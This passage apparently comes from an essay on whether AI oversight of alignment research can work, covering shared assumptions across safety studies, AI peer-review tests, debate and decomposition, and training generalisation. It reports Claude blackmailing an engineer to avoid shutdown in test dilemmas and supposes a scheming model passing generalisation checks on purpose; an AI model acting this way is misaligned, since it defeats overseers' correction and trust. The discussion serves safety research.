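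Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a study favours "safe" with a probability of 80% if the model is safe and 40% if it isn't. Before the studies, the two possibilities are equally likely. All ten studies then favour "safe". If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe is

$$\frac{0.4^{10}}{0.8^{10} + 0.4^{10}} = \frac{1}{2^{10} + 1} \approx 0.1\%.$$

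Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false. If it is false, each study has an 80% chance of favouring "safe" whether the model is safe or not. The calculation changes as follows:

1. If the model is safe, each study has an 80% chance of favouring "safe" either way, so the probability of ten such results is still $0.8^{10} \approx 0.1074$.
2. If the model is unsafe, the assumption is true with probability 0.8 and false with probability 0.2. The probability of ten such results is $0.8 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 0.0216$. Nearly all of this comes from the second term.
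3. The chance that the model is unsafe is therefore
$$\frac{0.0216}{0.1074 + 0.0216} \approx 17\%.$$

The risk is about 170 times what it seemed, although no individual study contained a mistake. More studies of the same kind hardly help.

| Studies, all favouring "safe" | Chance of "unsafe" if independent | Chance of "unsafe" with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
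| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 17% |

If $q$ is the chance that the assumption is false, the risk can't fall below $q/(1+q)$. Here $q$ is 20%, so the minimum is one in six. Unanimous results should make an overseer more suspicious of the assumption, because ten favourable studies are about twice as likely if it is false as if it is true. Seeing them raises the chance that it is false from 20% to 33%.

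An overseer would do better to look for different evidence. An eleventh study with results that supported "safe" without relying on the assumption would lower the risk from 17% to about 9%. Work that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 20% to 2% would lower the risk to about 2%.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight schemes don't handle this problem well. Debate, for example, usually treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, but only if the estimator knows how the subclaims are related.

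Comparing studies two at a time may not reveal how they are related, because three studies can be connected as a group even if no two of them are. Similarly, each half of the mismatch between miles and kilometres looked harmless alone. An overseer could have fewer relationships to understand if an agent picked out a few key studies, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### What AI reviewers catch

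Several groups have tested AI reviewers by planting errors in papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors came from 62 categories, ranging from faulty statistics to doubts about whether a study measured what it claimed to. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors, the most of any system, and the weakest commercial tool caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and all the systems together caught 93.

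The remaining seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the study's preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. No system flagged the omission, even though without this information a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

Adding different models uncovered more errors, but running the same model several times didn't. This fits the concern that copies of one model share blind spots, although Litvak didn't vary the settings that control how much a model's answers differ between runs. Litvak also didn't check how many of the reviewers' complaints were justified, which matters because GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and a reviewer that raises enough complaints will find some real errors by chance.

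According to Litvak, a research group at the University of Chicago ran a similar test across eight subject areas, and its best system found 71.6% of the planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and measured false alarms on clean copies. Their own reviewer divides the work into looking up cited papers, checking mathematics with computer algebra and running code to test numbers. It led in finding citation errors in astrophysics but not in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better.

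Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately chose errors that are objective and have a definite location, but a wrong framing often can't be traced to one place in a paper. For example, a reviewer could not have pointed to a particular line in Fizeau's paper as the source of its mistaken assumption of an aether.

AI reviewers do much worse in a test that is closer to judging an argument as a whole. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an experiment with 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best AI reviewer mentioned the error in 27% of cases, and three that used a much larger model did so in 15% to 21%. Many of the missed errors involved inconsistent numbers or reversed cause and effect. Sometimes the reviewer noticed the problem in its notes but left it out of the review. The scores may be low partly because the experiment didn't use the strongest models available.

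Some checkers don't assess a paper's framing at all. The system in *To Err Is Human* (2025) looks for mathematical mistakes, contradictions and miscalculations in published AI papers, and a second model removes false alarms. Both models are instructed not to comment on experimental design or novelty. This makes the checker's verdicts easier to confirm, but a low error count is little evidence of whether the paper's research question was sensible.

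None of these experiments planted a mistake that a whole field shared. The reviewers looked for departures from the original papers' framing, which was sound or at least accepted. An AI that learned a field's assumptions from thousands of papers might do well on such a test and still overlook a false assumption that the whole field shares, as physicists once shared a belief in the aether.

Missing ideas are another problem. The commenter who described the nerve-cell measurements pointed out that if an AI names something a paper has overlooked, a person can usually check it. But if the AI says the paper looks good, nobody can confirm that nothing is missing.

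### Asking what the studies assume

A defender of factored oversight can turn the problem into another subquestion by asking, "What do all these studies assume?" A worker can ask this without knowing the answer, and the question makes sense for almost any body of research. Specific requests also seem to help. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when researchers asked it for a general review, but did better when they asked it to look for errors.

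The question would work well for the ten safety studies if they all cited the persona selection model. But nineteenth-century physicists already knew they were assuming an aether. One worker would have listed that assumption, and another, asked how likely it was to be false, would probably have said it was practically certain to be true. Einstein also gave up a deeper assumption, that all observers agree on whether two distant events happen at the same time. Henri Poincaré had questioned this in 1898, but few physicists would have thought to list it.

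It could then help to ask what researchers would observe if each assumption were false. For the aether, this question would have encouraged experiments like Michelson and Morley's. It would also help to record how often scientists had rescued the assumption after a surprising result. As with the chessboard, somebody has to see several failures together. A worker who saw only the claim that the apparatus's arms shrank might find it plausible, but one who saw a long series of such repairs might start to doubt the aether.

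Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is useful whenever people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, even if some parts remain fuzzy. In the calculation above, an expert who can't estimate the risk from a new AI might still be able to estimate the chance that one theory of AI behaviour is wrong, which is a narrower question that other experts can debate. But the final risk depends heavily on that estimate. If experts' estimates range from 5% to 40%, the final risk ranges from about 5% to 29%, and this range accounts for doubt about only one assumption that somebody has identified.

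Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods such as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams engineers already use to record which pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so that people could read everything that mattered. The new studies would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. But an agent might predict the conclusions of nineteenth-century papers very well from a few studies that all assumed an aether, so this scoring method could preserve a shared mistake.

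A reader in the online discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* asked how its model of research would deal with lucky discoveries and ideas from outside the current framing, and why it had no theory of how science works. The complaint is reasonable, because scientists often escape a bad framing when somebody trained in another field brings a different one, as the chess players did with the mutilated board. Developers could imitate this by assigning agents with different training to the same question, and Litvak's results suggest that different models catch different errors.

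### Training on questions with answers

Developers could train AI on tasks with checkable answers and hope the skill carries over to hard judgements, instead of splitting those judgements into easier ones. Machine-learning researchers call this generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The developers hope it will then understand models well enough to design a test that really reveals dishonesty.

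The main problem is finding out whether this has worked. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, an agent can predict them perfectly and learn nothing useful about honesty. The obvious check is whether the agent designs good tests, but developers turned to generalisation because they couldn't judge that reliably. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory that predicts how training generalises or find a better way to evaluate the hard task, possibly by decomposing it. The second option would bring back the problem that generalisation was supposed to avoid.

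Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because people can judge how work was produced as well as the work itself. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider the authors' reputation and whether experts reviewed it. For AI, this means studying how a model behaves on problems people can check and examining its internal workings.

Suppose people can evaluate physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. Carlsmith suggests training a model on level 1 and testing it on level 2. If the skill carries over, that is some evidence that it will also carry over to level 3. He acknowledges that a scheming model could deliberately pass the test.

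Another commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that honest models could fail in the same way. A model may have learned to recognise what looks good to people instead of what is good. These are nearly the same at levels 1 and 2, so a model that learned either one would pass, and passing is almost no evidence of which it learned. They differ at level 3, where nobody can check. The ten studies had the same problem, because favourable results were just as likely when the assumption was false.

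Carlsmith doesn't think decomposition is sure to work. He doubts that a giant team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if they could split up the work and listen to AIs debate it. But he points out that the immediate goal is to evaluate research that is only as good as top human experts' work, which should be much easier than evaluating a superintelligence's. He would first automate experimental research, where results provide feedback, and then use that automated research to test oversight methods for conceptual questions. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, because they want to automate sciences such as biology.

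The first part of this plan already works on a small scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known problems in small models, including deception and flattery. For each problem, the agents proposed training methods and tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten problems, their leading methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents could work on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

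The agents' best methods outperformed experienced human researchers' best ideas on all seven problems the researchers had worked on. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts. People had also chosen the problems and the benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner regard this as a sensible division of labour, and it leaves the judgement about framing with people.

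### Mixed results from training Claude

Anthropic has direct evidence on whether good behaviour generalises. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training data for addressing a failure in which Claude sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
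|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that resembled the test, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Judged by the test alone, the two approaches would have seemed equally good.

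The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can generalise better than only showing it examples of that behaviour.

This is encouraging for Carlsmith's approach, but the researchers could see which training generalised only because people can reliably recognise blackmail, even in an unfamiliar setting. Overseers have no equally reliable way to check whether an AI can recognise a bad research framing. Kutasov and colleagues also say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't cover.

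Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training fixed little beyond the test. But it suggests that developers can't yet count on finding data that generalises.

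Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers learn less about how a model works from reading what it writes. The team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly and to predict how training will affect its behaviour.

Researchers could test generalisation on questions of judgement whose answers somebody already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can evaluate but non-experts can't, or research that scientists completed after a model's training data ended. A developer could train a model on checkable tasks, show it the early papers from such a project, ask which assumptions would fail, and compare its answers with the later results. These tests couldn't include mistakes that a field hasn't discovered yet, so researchers would still have to extrapolate from past errors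 to present ones.
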